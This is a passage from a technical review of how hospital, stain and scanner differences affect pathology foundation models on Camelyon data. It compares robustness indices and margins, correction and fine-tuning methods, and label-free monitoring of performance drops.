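| Normal | Radboud | 1 |

Two versions of the index exist, and they turn these counts into different numbers. De Jong and colleagues divide the number of neighbours with the same tissue by the number from the same hospital:

R = same tissue / same hospital = (4 + 2) / (4 + 3) = 0.86

This ratio can exceed 1. If all ten neighbours were tumour patches and five came from Utrecht, it would be 2.

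PathoROB leaves out the four neighbours that match in both respects and the one that matches in neither, because their closeness doesn't show whether tissue or hospital is responsible. It keeps the two neighbours with the same tissue from another hospital (SO) and the three with other tissue from the same hospital (OS):

index = SO / (SO + OS) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40

This version runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the balance point. The same ten neighbours therefore score 0.86 on one scale and 0.40 on the other. Both values mean that the hospital outweighs the tissue, but their sizes can't be compared.

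Both versions add up the counts over all patches before dividing. If a second patch had one SO neighbour and no OS neighbours, PathoROB's index for the two patches would be 3/6, or 0.50, rather than 0.70, the average of 0.40 and 1.00. A patch whose ten neighbours all match it in both tissue and hospital adds nothing to either count.

De Jong and colleagues' ratio has a ceiling of about 4 on their dataset, because each cancer type came from three to five centres. Even if an embedding contained no hospital information, some neighbours would come from the same hospital by chance, so the ratio would not grow without limit, contrary to what they write. Using the 50 nearest neighbours, they measured 1.2 for Virchow2, 0.93 for UNI2-h and the first Virchow, 0.88 for UNI and 0.74 for Phikon-v2.

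For wrong predictions of cancer type with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours behind the error came from the same centre as the misclassified patch. With no hospital effect, a fifth of them would have done so.

### Scores on the Camelyon slides

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a study of prostate-cancer models, reports PathoROB scores from 0.463 to 0.877. These scores are presumably averages over datasets, because scores on the Camelyon slides alone vary much more. PathoROB's Camelyon set has 20,400 patches from Radboud and Utrecht, with 5,100 for each combination of hospital and tissue type. The two hospitals are probably one of the training hospitals and the test hospital of Camelyon17-WILDS.

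Grisi and colleagues recomputed the index on this set for 20 pathology models and for DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs. The table shows 13 of these 21 models. The two accuracy columns give the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of predicting a patch's tissue and hospital from its nearest neighbours.

| Model | Slides used in pre-training | Tissue | Hospital | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
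| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.842 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.806 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 100,000, then captioned images | 97.1 | 91.3 | 0.774 |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 98.0 | 94.4 | 0.751 |
| H-optimus-1 | over 1 million | 98.6 | 97.8 | 0.664 |
| CONCH | 21,400, then captioned images | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.662 |
| DINOv2-B | none | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.561 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.515 |
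| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 0.375 |
| MUSK | about 33,000, with captioned images | 95.8 | 98.3 | 0.366 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.108 |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.019 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.013 |

Every pathology model in the table identifies the tissue at least 95% of the time, yet the index ranges from almost 0 to 0.84. The models also differ in BIFOLD's two-dimensional maps of the embeddings, where Phikon-v2's patches split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split first into tumour and normal and then by hospital.

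A model can have a high index without being good at the task. DINOv2-B has a higher index than UNI2-h even though it is much worse at recognising tumour, because its embeddings also separate the two hospitals less sharply.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also cites PathoROB's correlation of 0.692 between the amount of pre-training data and robustness. The trend appears within model families, from UNI to UNI2-h and from Virchow to Virchow2. But Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides and scored lowest in the table, while GenBio-PathFM scored highest with about 177,000. Larger collections also tend to cover more laboratories and to be used to train larger networks, so the correlation can't show that adding slides alone would improve robustness.

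### What captions change

BIFOLD reports that vision-language models were among the most robust in PathoROB. The closest to a direct test of training on captions is the comparison between UNI and CONCHv1.5, which was built by further training UNI's image network on 1.26 million image-caption pairs. On the Camelyon set, the robustness index rose from 0.108 for UNI to 0.774 for CONCHv1.5. Accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 99.9% to 91.3%, while accuracy at classifying tissue fell by only about one percentage point.

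A likely reason is that captions describe tissue and rarely mention how pink the stain looks. Images of metastatic carcinoma from different laboratories get similar captions, so the training moves their embeddings closer together. A feature that records the laboratory doesn't help match an image to its text. The comparison isn't controlled, because the second stage also added new images. MUSK, another vision-language model, scored only 0.366, so training on captions doesn't guarantee the effect.

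A higher index does not ensure better classification either. CONCH has a much higher index than UNI, but its probe scored lower on Camelyon17-WILDS. The index also compares only image embeddings, so it cannot detect a badly placed text prompt.

### When the hospital predicts the label

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 patches each from hospital A, where 90% show tumour, and hospital B, where 10% do. A classifier that uses only the hospital a patch came from can label every patch from A as tumour and every patch from B as normal. It gets 900 right at each hospital, so its accuracy is 90%. If both hospitals later send equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, its accuracy falls to 50%. If the original proportions swap, it falls to 10%.

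A real probe uses both tissue and hospital, and the hospital can still overturn the evidence from the cells. If the probe has learned the training mixture accurately, it combines the two by multiplication:

odds of tumour = odds from the tissue alone × ratio of tumour to normal at that hospital

If a patch's cells favour tumour by 5 to 1 and the tumour-to-normal ratio at hospital B is 1 to 9, the combined odds are 5 to 9. That is a 36% probability of tumour, so the probe calls the patch normal. The same cells at hospital A would give odds of 45 to 1. A patch with stronger evidence, 100 to 1, would still be classified as tumour at B, with a probability of 92%. Ambiguous patches are therefore the first to be misclassified.

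In the training mixture, patches from hospital B are less likely to show tumour, so the probe makes the best possible use of the hospital information by scoring them lower. This does harm when the probe is applied to a different mixture, or to a hospital with a stain similar to B's but different patients.

Kömen and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study with CAMELYON16. They trained linear probes on 30,000 patches, half of them tumour in every version, and changed only how the tumour patches were divided between the hospitals. In the first version, each hospital had as many tumour as normal patches. In the next two, the tumour share was 67% at Radboud and 33% at Utrecht, then 83% and 17%. In the last, every tumour patch came from Radboud and every normal patch from Utrecht. The test set reversed this, with normal patches from Radboud and tumour patches from Utrecht.

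Probes trained on the balanced mixture scored above 90% even on this reversed test. Accuracy was significantly lower with the 83% and 17% mixture, and it fell below chance when hospital and label matched completely in training. Virchow and UNI did slightly better than older models, although the hospital was just as easy to predict from their embeddings. The validation patches had the same skewed mixture as the training patches, so a developer who looked only at the validation score would not have seen the drop.

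The test was deliberately extreme and used only four slides, each supplying 2,500 of the 10,000 test patches. With so few slides, the exact accuracies are uncertain, but accuracy collapsed in all the models.

PathoROB extends the design by strengthening the link between hospital and label in steps. It measures the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. Hospitals A and B above would give a V of 0.8. The size of the training set and the overall shares of each class and hospital stay the same at each step. PathoROB then tests the probe on a balanced set from the same hospitals and another from hospitals outside the training data. For Camelyon, the second set has 2,002 patches from three centres.

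In BIFOLD's example of the resulting harm, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier had linked with healthy tissue. By the formula above, this link outweighs strong evidence from the cells only when it is very tight. If 99% of a hospital's training patches were normal, odds of 50 to 1 in favour of tumour from the tissue alone would shrink to about 1 to 2. Training data could be this skewed if a cancer centre supplied nearly all the malignant slides and a screening laboratory supplied the normal ones.

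### Why probes on Camelyon17-WILDS still score near 99%

Camelyon17-WILDS removes this shortcut at the hospital level because its classes are balanced within each hospital. Cramér's V between hospital and label is 0, and a classifier that used only the hospital would reach 50% training accuracy. The probe can lower its training error only by using features of the tissue or of individual slides.

The embeddings can then hold strong hospital information without lowering the probe's accuracy. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers. The first is 0 at Radboud and 10 at Utrecht, and the second is 0 for normal tissue and 1 for tumour, with a little random variation in both. A tumour patch from Utrecht lies about 1 unit from Utrecht's normal patches and 10 units from Radboud's tumour patches, so the hospital dominates the distances and the robustness index is close to 0. Yet a probe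 that uses only the second number separates tumour from normal perfectly at both hospitals. With balanced labels, giving weight to the first number doesn't help the probe fit the training data.

UNI and Phikon-v2 nearly fit this description. Both have a very low index on Camelyon, yet their probes scored above 97% at the WILDS test hospital. Koyun's single-hospital probes work for a related reason. When all the training patches come from one hospital, the hospital is the same for tumour and normal patches, so it can't help predict the label.

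Neither design protects against every shortcut, since a single slide's shade can still correlate with the label. An experiment with the 2021 baseline network is consistent with this. When Koh and colleagues chose the network's settings by accuracy on other patches from the training slides, it scored 98.7% on those patches but 65.8% at the test hospital. Choosing the settings by accuracy at the validation hospital instead raised the test score by 4.5 points. That difference is modest compared with the variation between runs, and the experiment didn't isolate slide colour as the cause.

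A near-perfect probe score on Camelyon17-WILDS is evidence that a model's features can separate tumour from normal tissue at an unfamiliar hospital when the training labels are balanced. It is little evidence of how well a probe would work if it were trained on slides collected without balancing, with a different mix of cases from each source.

### A margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues published their alternative to the index in July 2026. Litjens, one of its three developers, was also first author of the paper describing the CAMELYON slides. They call the measure the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin, or CRoMa. For each patch, it finds the five nearest patches with the same tissue from another hospital and the five nearest with other tissue from the same hospital, however far away they are. With d_SO and d_OS as the average distances to these two groups,

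margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

If a Utrecht tumour patch lies 0.30 from the nearest Radboud tumour patches and 0.20 from the nearest Utrecht normal patches, its margin is (0.20 − 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30), or −0.2. For this patch, the difference in hospital matters more than the difference in tissue. With the distances swapped, the margin would be +0.2. Multiplying all of a model's distances by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so a model can't raise its margin by spreading its embeddings out.

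Unlike the margin, the index counts neighbours without regard to how close they are, gives one total for the whole dataset, and drops every patch that has no SO or OS neighbour within its limited neighbourhood. Grisi and colleagues followed PathoROB's procedure, which picks a neighbourhood size that suits tissue classification, and arrived at 11 neighbours for Camelyon. Between 86% and 93% of those neighbours matched the patch in both tissue and hospital, so the index dropped most patches. Only 9.6% of patches contributed to UNI's score of 0.108, compared with 31.4% for Virchow2.

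UNI's median margin is −0.03, so the two influences are nearly equal for a typical patch. Its low index comes from a minority of patches where the hospital dominates. Hibou-L has a similarly low index, but its median margin is −0.44, so its embeddings are arranged by hospital.

The three developers also tested whether distance was the main thing missing from the index, using a version that gives closer neighbours more weight but keeps the rest of the calculation. No model's score on Camelyon moved by more than 0.07, and the ranking hardly changed. The missing patches and the single total were larger problems.

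With a value for each patch, we can see how many patches are vulnerable and how badly. The table gives results on Camelyon for five models. The last column is the average margin of the worst tenth of patches.

| Model | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or below | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
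| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but CONCH has many more patches where the hospital dominates. Midnight-12k has a higher median than H-optimus-1 but a much worse bottom tenth. The bottom tenth averaged below zero in all 20 pathology models.

The margin adds less as a way to rank models, since its ranking on Camelyon correlates at 0.95 with the index's. Grisi and colleagues also ran PathoROB's skewed training mixtures on the 20 models and measured how much accuracy each lost. The median margin's rank correlation with resistance to that loss was 0.88 at the training hospitals and 0.64 at unfamiliar ones. The index did about as well, at 0.86 and 0.65. Both predict resistance less well at new hospitals, where a probe can fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut it learned.

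Camelyon is also the hardest of the tile datasets tested. Seven of the 20 models had a negative median there, compared with one model on a dataset of four cancer types and none on oesophageal tissue. A model that does poorly on Camelyon may therefore be less affected elsewhere.

Newer models have improved on these figures. The margin's code page, *croma*, now covers 26 models and lists RudolfV-2-S at 0.32 on Camelyon and Mascaret at 0.29, with the worst tenth at −0.02 for both. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes Mascaret, a version of Midnight-12k fine-tuned for robustness. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* also reports average index scores of nearly 0.9 after fine-tuning, with the largest gains on Camelyon.

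Calculating the margin requires labels for both tissue and hospital. It can't be used to detect variation that nobody has recorded, and a hospital label combines stain, scanner, tissue handling and patient mix. A hospital that has just acquired a detector and has no labelled patches can use published margins to choose a model, but it can't calculate the margin for its own slides.

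## Reducing the effect of stain and scanner

Developers can try to remove the effects of stain and scanner from the images, the embeddings or the model's weights. The most direct test of each method is tumour accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training labels. Recent studies more often report the robustness index, which measures whether a patch's nearest neighbours share its tissue type or only its hospital. The index is weaker evidence, because a probe can work well on embeddings that contain a lot of hospital information, as UNI's did on Camelyon17-WILDS.

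### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation recolours each image to match a reference slide. The common Macenko method relies on how dye absorbs light. If one layer of dye lets half the light through, two layers let a quarter through, so brightness does not fall in proportion to the amount of dye. Optical density does rise in proportion to it:

OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

Here I is a pixel's brightness in one colour channel and I₀ is the brightness of blank glass. Each dye absorbs red, green and blue light in fixed proportions, which form its stain vector. A pixel's three optical densities are then a mixture of the haematoxylin vector v_H and the eosin vector v_E, where h and e are the amounts of each dye:

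OD = h · v_H + e · v_E

The program works in five steps:

1. It converts every pixel to optical density and discards the nearly colourless ones, which show glass.
2. It finds the plane that best fits the remaining pixels, since every mixture of two vectors lies in one plane.
3. It takes the two extreme directions within that plane as the stain vectors, ignoring the outermost 1% of pixels at each end.
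4. It solves for h and e in each pixel.
5. It rescales h and e so that their highest values match the reference slide's, then rebuilds the image with the reference's stain vectors.

A typical haematoxylin vector is (0.65, 0.70, 0.29). If blank glass has a brightness of 255, a nucleus with h = 1 has red, green and blue values of 57, 51 and 131, a dark blue-purple. With half as much dye (h = 0.5), its values would be 121, 114 and 183, and doubling h would restore the darker colour.

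Stain normalisation needs no labels from the new hospital and can treat each slide separately. However, it cannot distinguish a pale stain from pale tissue. Dark nuclei are one sign of cancer, and normalising each patch separately gives the darkest nuclei in a tumour patch and a normal patch the same darkness. Estimating the stain from the whole slide preserves the contrast between patches on that slide, but still removes differences between slides. Patches full of lymphocytes, which are common in lymph nodes, also contain little eosin, so they give a poor estimate of the eosin stain vector.

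*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out that normalisation doesn't correct blur, resolution or compression. In the 2024 CAMELYON16 experiments by Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, classifiers still identified the hospital almost perfectly after standard colour correction. That result concerns hospital identification, so it doesn't show whether normalisation helps or harms tumour detection at an unfamiliar hospital.

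### Colour augmentation

Augmentation varies the colours of the training images. It leaves the new hospital's images unchanged and needs no data from that hospital. A program can multiply each patch's h and e by random numbers, for example between 0.8 and 1.2, or change hue and brightness directly.

Colour augmentation can improve accuracy at held-out hospitals. When Tomar and colleagues trained a network on images from one centre, random colour changes during training raised both the lowest and the highest accuracy among the other four centres by more than 20 points. Their network was pre-trained on everyday photographs, so a pathology foundation model would probably gain less.

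To train a linear probe with colour augmentation, the developer has to embed every patch again in each new colour. Ten versions of the WILDS training set would take about three million passes through the encoder instead of 300,000. All versions of a patch share a label, so training penalises weights that give them very different scores. This helps only if the frozen embeddings contain a direction that separates tumour from normal tissue under every stain. Strong augmentation can also make the classifier ignore how dark nuclei are, which is sometimes useful evidence of cancer.

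### Batch correction

Batch correction adjusts the embeddings so that those from different hospitals have similar averages and spreads. ComBat, a method from gene-expression research, corrects each number in an embedding separately:

z* = (z − α − xβ − γ) / δ + α + xβ

Here z is the original number, α is its overall average, and xβ is the part explained by the patch's known properties, such as its tissue label. γ is the hospital's shift, and δ is its spread relative to the other hospitals. ComBat estimates γ and δ from a sample of the hospital's patches and, when the sample is small, pulls each estimate towards the average estimate across all the numbers in the embedding.

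The correction therefore needs a sample of patches from each new hospital. The patches need not be labelled, but without labels the xβ term drops out, and the correction can adjust for a difference in how common tumour is as if it were a difference in stain.

Suppose one number in the embedding averages 0 for normal patches and 1 for tumour patches at the training hospitals, with equal numbers of each, so α is 0.5. The probe's threshold is also 0.5. A new scanner adds 2 to every value, and the spread is left uncorrected (δ = 1).

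| Tumour share in the new sample | Sample average | Estimated γ | Normal patches after correction | Tumour patches after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2.05 | 1.55 | 0.45 | 1.45 |

When only 5% of patches contain tumour, normal patches end up just below the threshold, so slight variation causes false alarms. This problem would not show up on Camelyon17-WILDS, because half of its patches contain tumour. If one training hospital supplied only tumour and another only normal tissue, giving the two hospitals the same average would also remove the average difference between tumour and normal.

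In PathoROB, Kömen and colleagues combined several corrections that developers can apply after pre-training. These corrections, together with the choice of more robust models, considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. This is stronger evidence than a higher robustness index alone because it concerns the predictions of classifiers built on the embeddings.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* suggests why correcting the embeddings may not be enough. In a two-dimensional map of H-optimus-0's embeddings of the same tissue, a change of scanner mostly shifted the whole cloud of points without changing its shape. Subtracting an average could undo that shift. A harder test used 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines, and searched for each small tile's matches from the other scanners among many near-identical neighbours. Mean average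 precision (1 is a perfect ranking) rose from 0.91 with the original model to 0.99 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the improvement appear about eight layers earlier in the network.

The developers conclude that correcting only the final embeddings can reduce the scanner effect but not remove it. That is plausible, but they did not apply batch correction in this test, so how much of the gap it would close is unknown.

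### Small networks on top of frozen features

Another approach freezes the encoder and trains a small network, or adaptor, to transform the encoder's embeddings before classification. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, trains the adaptor against a classifier that predicts the hospital. The hospital classifier learns to reduce its error, while the adaptor receives the same training signal with the sign reversed and learns to increase that error. Zhang trains a disease classifier at the same time so that the adaptor keeps features useful for diagnosis.

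Zhang tested the method on 4,029 patches of two types of breast cancer from four hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas. With UNI's embeddings, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58. Accuracy in identifying the cancer type stayed at 93%, though the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.96. With Phikon-v2, accuracy in identifying the hospital fell from 92% to 48%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common hospitals.

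The training and validation patches came from the same four hospitals, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy at a new one. Zhang also kept only patches whose cancer type CONCH predicted correctly with more than 80% confidence, and a loss of subtler biological information might not show up on such clear examples. The method requires a hospital label for each training patch but no data from the new hospital.

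Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, use matched scans instead of hospital labels. Their ScanGen loss compares an embedding with one of the same specimen from another scanner and one of a different specimen from the same scanner:

loss = (1 − α) · d_same² + α · max(0, r − d_diff)²

Here d_same is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two scans of one specimen, and d_diff is the distance between the two specimens on one scanner. Minimising the loss draws the embeddings of the two scans together and pushes those of the two specimens apart until their distance reaches r, which was about 1. As in self-supervised pre-training, the second term stops the network from giving every slide the same embedding. The weight α was between 0.12 and 0.21.

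The task was to predict from a lung-cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Training used 1,144 public slides with mutation labels. Carloni and colleagues also scanned 323 specimens on six scanners, using 54 for training with the loss, 45 to choose settings and 224 for testing. Scanner variation in the table is the spread of a specimen's scores across the six scanners, divided by the size of their average.

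| Model | Scanner variation without ScanGen | With ScanGen | Mutation AUC without ScanGen | With ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

The AUC rose for all five models, so the loss did not remove the information needed for this task. But the increases are small for 224 test specimens and could partly be chance. The variation measure is a ratio, so adding the same positive amount to every score can shrink it without reducing the disagreement between scanners.

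The training and test specimens came from the same collection and the same six scanners, so the test covers new patients but no new scanner. In a separate experiment, Carloni and colleagues trained on fewer scanners and still tested on all six. Three scanners cut the variation by 27%, and the gains levelled off at five. Training on two similar Leica scanners helped least, so the variety of scanners matters as well as their number. Because all the scans came from the same stained slides, training with this loss can't make the network ignore differences in staining. To include its own scanner, a hospital would have to rescan slides already scanned on other machines.

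### Fine-tuning the encoder on matched tissue

Fine-tuning for robustness changes the encoder, so one adapted model can serve many tasks. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning for tumour detection, it needs no tumour labels. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, published in November 2026, describes a recipe for it called SPECTRA.

SPECTRA trains on PLISM, a public set of 46 human tissue types. Its makers stained neighbouring sections with 13 H&E recipes and scanned each on seven machines, which gives 91 slides. Software aligned the slides so that each of 16,278 locations shows nearly the same tissue in all of them. Each training step draws two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 locations. For every tile from one combination, the model should give the highest similarity to the tile from the same location in the other:

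loss = −log [ exp(s_match / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity, τ is 0.07, and the sum runs over all 900 candidate tiles. If the other 899 all had the same similarity, the matching tile's similarity would need to be about 0.48 higher for it to receive a probability of one half. The candidates all share one stain and one scanner, so the model can't find the match by recognising either and has to use the tissue.

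SPECTRA trains only LoRA's added matrices. For a weight matrix W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are narrow matrices. For a W of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, adapters of width 32 have about 66,000 numbers to train instead of 1.05 million. The best versions appeared after only 100 to 200 training steps.

The recipe raised the average robustness index of each of the seven models tested, by amounts ranging from 0.048 for Virchow2 to 0.366 for Phikon-v2. The gains were largest on Camelyon. An earlier recipe, published in July 2026 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average for ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. The table gives the Camelyon index before and after each recipe for four models that appear in both studies. The last column gives the accuracy of predicting tissue from nearest neighbours before and after the November recipe.

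| Model | Index, July recipe | Index, November recipe | Tissue accuracy, November recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 → 0.702 | 0.023 → 0.775 | 95.5 → 96.5 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 → 0.907 | 0.478 → 0.884 | 97.6 → 97.5 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.703 → 0.933 | 0.678 → 0.919 | 98.2 → 98.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 → 0.935 | 0.806 → 0.916 | 98.8 → 98.2 |

The hospital's influence on the embeddings fell sharply, but the models' accuracy at recognising tumour barely changed. The accuracy column doesn't measure performance at an unseen hospital, because a patch's nearest neighbours can come from its own hospital. The stable accuracy does suggest that the recipe removed little tumour information.

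The index gains in the November study are somewhat optimistic because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. A cleaner test was to match tiles across 41 combinations that included at least one scanner or stain absent from training. Fine-tuning raised the share of tiles matched correctly between scanners from 75–98%, depending on the model, to at least 99%, and between stains from 56–83% to 88–93%. Matching between stains was harder, though part of the remaining error may arise because differently stained sections don't contain exactly the same cells.

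The July recipe was not trained on slides from any of the five Camelyon hospitals. In the original Phikon-v2, embeddings from the three hospitals with 3DHistech scans formed one cloud, while those from Utrecht and LabPON formed their own. An automatic grouping of the embeddings agreed with the hospitals at 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and with tumour status at 0.00. After fine-tuning, agreement was 0.01 with the hospitals and 0.67 with tumour status. The recipe worked less well for the older model Phikon, whose agreement with tumour status rose from 0.011 to only 0.244.

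Nobody outside the company that developed the July recipe can reproduce it, because the paper doesn't disclose the training data or the objective. The paper reports no trade-off between robustness and performance. Its averages over several benchmarks support this, but the linear-probe score fell for four of the ten models, including UNI2-h, which dropped from 86.3 to 85.5.

In the November results, scores on a task with 32 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas fell after fine-tuning in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. In that archive, each code for the hospital that supplied a sample corresponds to one cancer type, so the original models may have been using the hospital as a shortcut. Fine-tuning could also have removed real biological information, and the experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Calibration also worsened for four of the seven models, so a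 hospital may need to reset its threshold after switching to a fine-tuned version.

Both recipes use data that developers collect in advance, so a new hospital doesn't need to supply any. Most of the evidence for them is the index and average scores on other tasks. It is reasonable to expect the recipes to improve tumour detection at an unfamiliar hospital, but these averages don't test that directly.

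Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, combine an adapter with strong image augmentation, which doesn't require matched slides. They use DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length and the direction of each column of the weight matrix separately:

W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

Here m holds the trained lengths, and the division scales every column of W + BA to length 1. Across three tissue datasets, the adapted models' features showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from. Bøe and colleagues say only that the features may be more robust, so their results are weak evidence of higher accuracy at new hospitals.

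### Robustness from pre-training

More varied pre-training can reduce the hospital's influence without a separate correction. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on 5.5 million slides from two German hospitals and the Mayo Clinic. The model's Camelyon index was 0.940, against 0.544 for UNI2-h, but its balanced accuracy on PatchCamelyon was only one point higher, at 96.1% against 95.1%. The accuracy gap may be small because PatchCamelyon tests probes on the same hospitals that supplied their labels.

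Alber and colleagues changed the slides, the model size and the training recipe together, so we can't tell which change raised the index. A hospital can easily choose such a model because doing so requires no local data, but few institutions could train one.

### Self-learning on the new hospital's images

Before pathology foundation models, some of the largest gains on Camelyon17-WILDS came from adapting a network to the new hospital's unlabelled images. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) started from one of the 2021 baseline DenseNet-121 networks, which scored 63.1% at the test hospital.

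They first replaced the averages and spreads stored in the network's batch-normalisation layers with values calculated from the new images. This works like batch correction, but at many layers inside the network. Accuracy rose to 88.0%. They then adjusted the small set of scale and shift weights that follow these layers to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

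Entropy is highest when the predicted probability of tumour, p, is 0.5 and falls as the prediction becomes more certain. Raising p for a patch from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers its entropy from 0.61 to 0.33. Accuracy reached 91.6%. Another version, which trained the network on its own predicted labels with a loss that is less affected by wrong labels, reached 91.0%.

The method improved tumour accuracy at a held-out hospital, but it needed that hospital's images. Rusak and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the number of training rounds with labels from the validation hospital. With poor settings, training can collapse, because a network can also lower its entropy by confidently giving every patch the same label. Even when accuracy improves, the network's predicted probabilities can become less reliable. On corrupted everyday photographs, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy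 grew from 2.3 to 10.6 points.

The test patches were also half tumour. On a hospital's ordinary slides, the new averages would come mostly from normal tissue, and the correction could fail in the same way as batch correction. Self-learning did not help on two other WILDS datasets whose test images came from many sources, so a laboratory that receives slides from many hospitals might not benefit either.

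Self-learning is now mainly of historical interest for this benchmark. Most pathology foundation models are transformers, which normalise each image with its own statistics, so they have no stored averages to replace. UNI's linear probe also scored higher than self-learning at the test hospital, without using any of that hospital's images in training.

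## Detecting a performance drop without labels

A hospital can't calculate a tumour detector's accuracy from its output alone, because the calculation also requires the correct answers. The pathologist's report arrives later, describes the whole slide instead of single patches, and the detector may have influenced it. Most clinical AI also has no mechanism for monitoring after publication, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), which describes imaging AI at six hospitals.

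Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs that need no labels, either in the images or in the model's probabilities.

### Comparing new images with old ones

Input monitoring keeps a reference set of images on which the detector worked well and measures how far new images differ from it. Guan and Zhou, who ran PathGen-CLIP zero-shot on Camelyon17-WILDS, used four such scores, presumably calculated on the model's 512-number embeddings:

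- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. If k(x, y) is a similarity that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 with distance, its square is avg k(old, old) + avg k(new, new) − 2 · avg k(old, new). It is 0 when the two sets have the same distribution.
- Wasserstein distance treats one set as a pile of sand and gives the smallest average distance the grains must travel to form the other pile.
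- Mahalanobis distance measures how far embeddings lie from the reference average, in units of the reference set's own spread. A shift counts for more along a direction in which the reference patches hardly vary.
- The classifier two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old images from new. The classifier's AUC is the shift score.

Because the scores have different scales, Guan and Zhou divided each one by a baseline, which was the average score of 20 batches of 5,000 reference patches compared with the whole reference set. At both new hospitals, maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance were about 25 times the baseline. Mahalanobis distance was about 130 times the baseline at centre 1 and 270 times at centre 2. The classifier's AUC was twice its baseline, which means near-perfect separation if that baseline was close to 0.5.

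All four scores would have raised an alarm at both hospitals, but PathGen-CLIP's AUC fell only at centre 1. It rose slightly at centre 2, where the Mahalanobis distance was larger. The shift scores measure how the embeddings move in all 512 directions, but only movement along the classifier's weight vector w affects the diagnosis.

The baseline also inflates the ratios. Guan and Zhou drew the baseline batches from the reference set itself, so the baseline reflects little more than sampling noise. Ten new slides from a reference hospital would differ from that set because they come from different patients and staining days. A hospital that copied this baseline could get alarms from its own routine slides.

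Significance tests have the same problem. DomainSAT, Guan and Zhou's free software for these comparisons, includes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a single number in two sets. With 5,000 new patches and 33,560 old ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level once the cumulative distributions are about two percentage points apart at any value. The test also assumes that patches are independent, but patches from the same slide are not.

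### A confidence index

Guan and Zhou's alternative uses the model's tumour probabilities. Their Confidence-based Degradation Index is twice the average distance of the tumour probability p from 0.5:

index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

It is 0 if every prediction is 0.5, and it is 1 if every prediction is 0 or 1. The table gives four invented predictions of each kind.

| Predictions | Tumour probabilities | Distances from 0.5 | Index |
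|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Hesitant | 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.175 |

A second version subtracts the average entropy from 1, using base-2 logarithms so that a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1. It gives 0.62 for the confident predictions and 0.03 for the hesitant ones.

At centre 1, where the AUC fell by 0.23 to 0.25, the index fell by about 0.05 to 0.06 in all 20 batches. At centre 2, where the AUC didn't fall, the index rose by 0.09 to 0.12. The entropy version of the index moved in the same directions.

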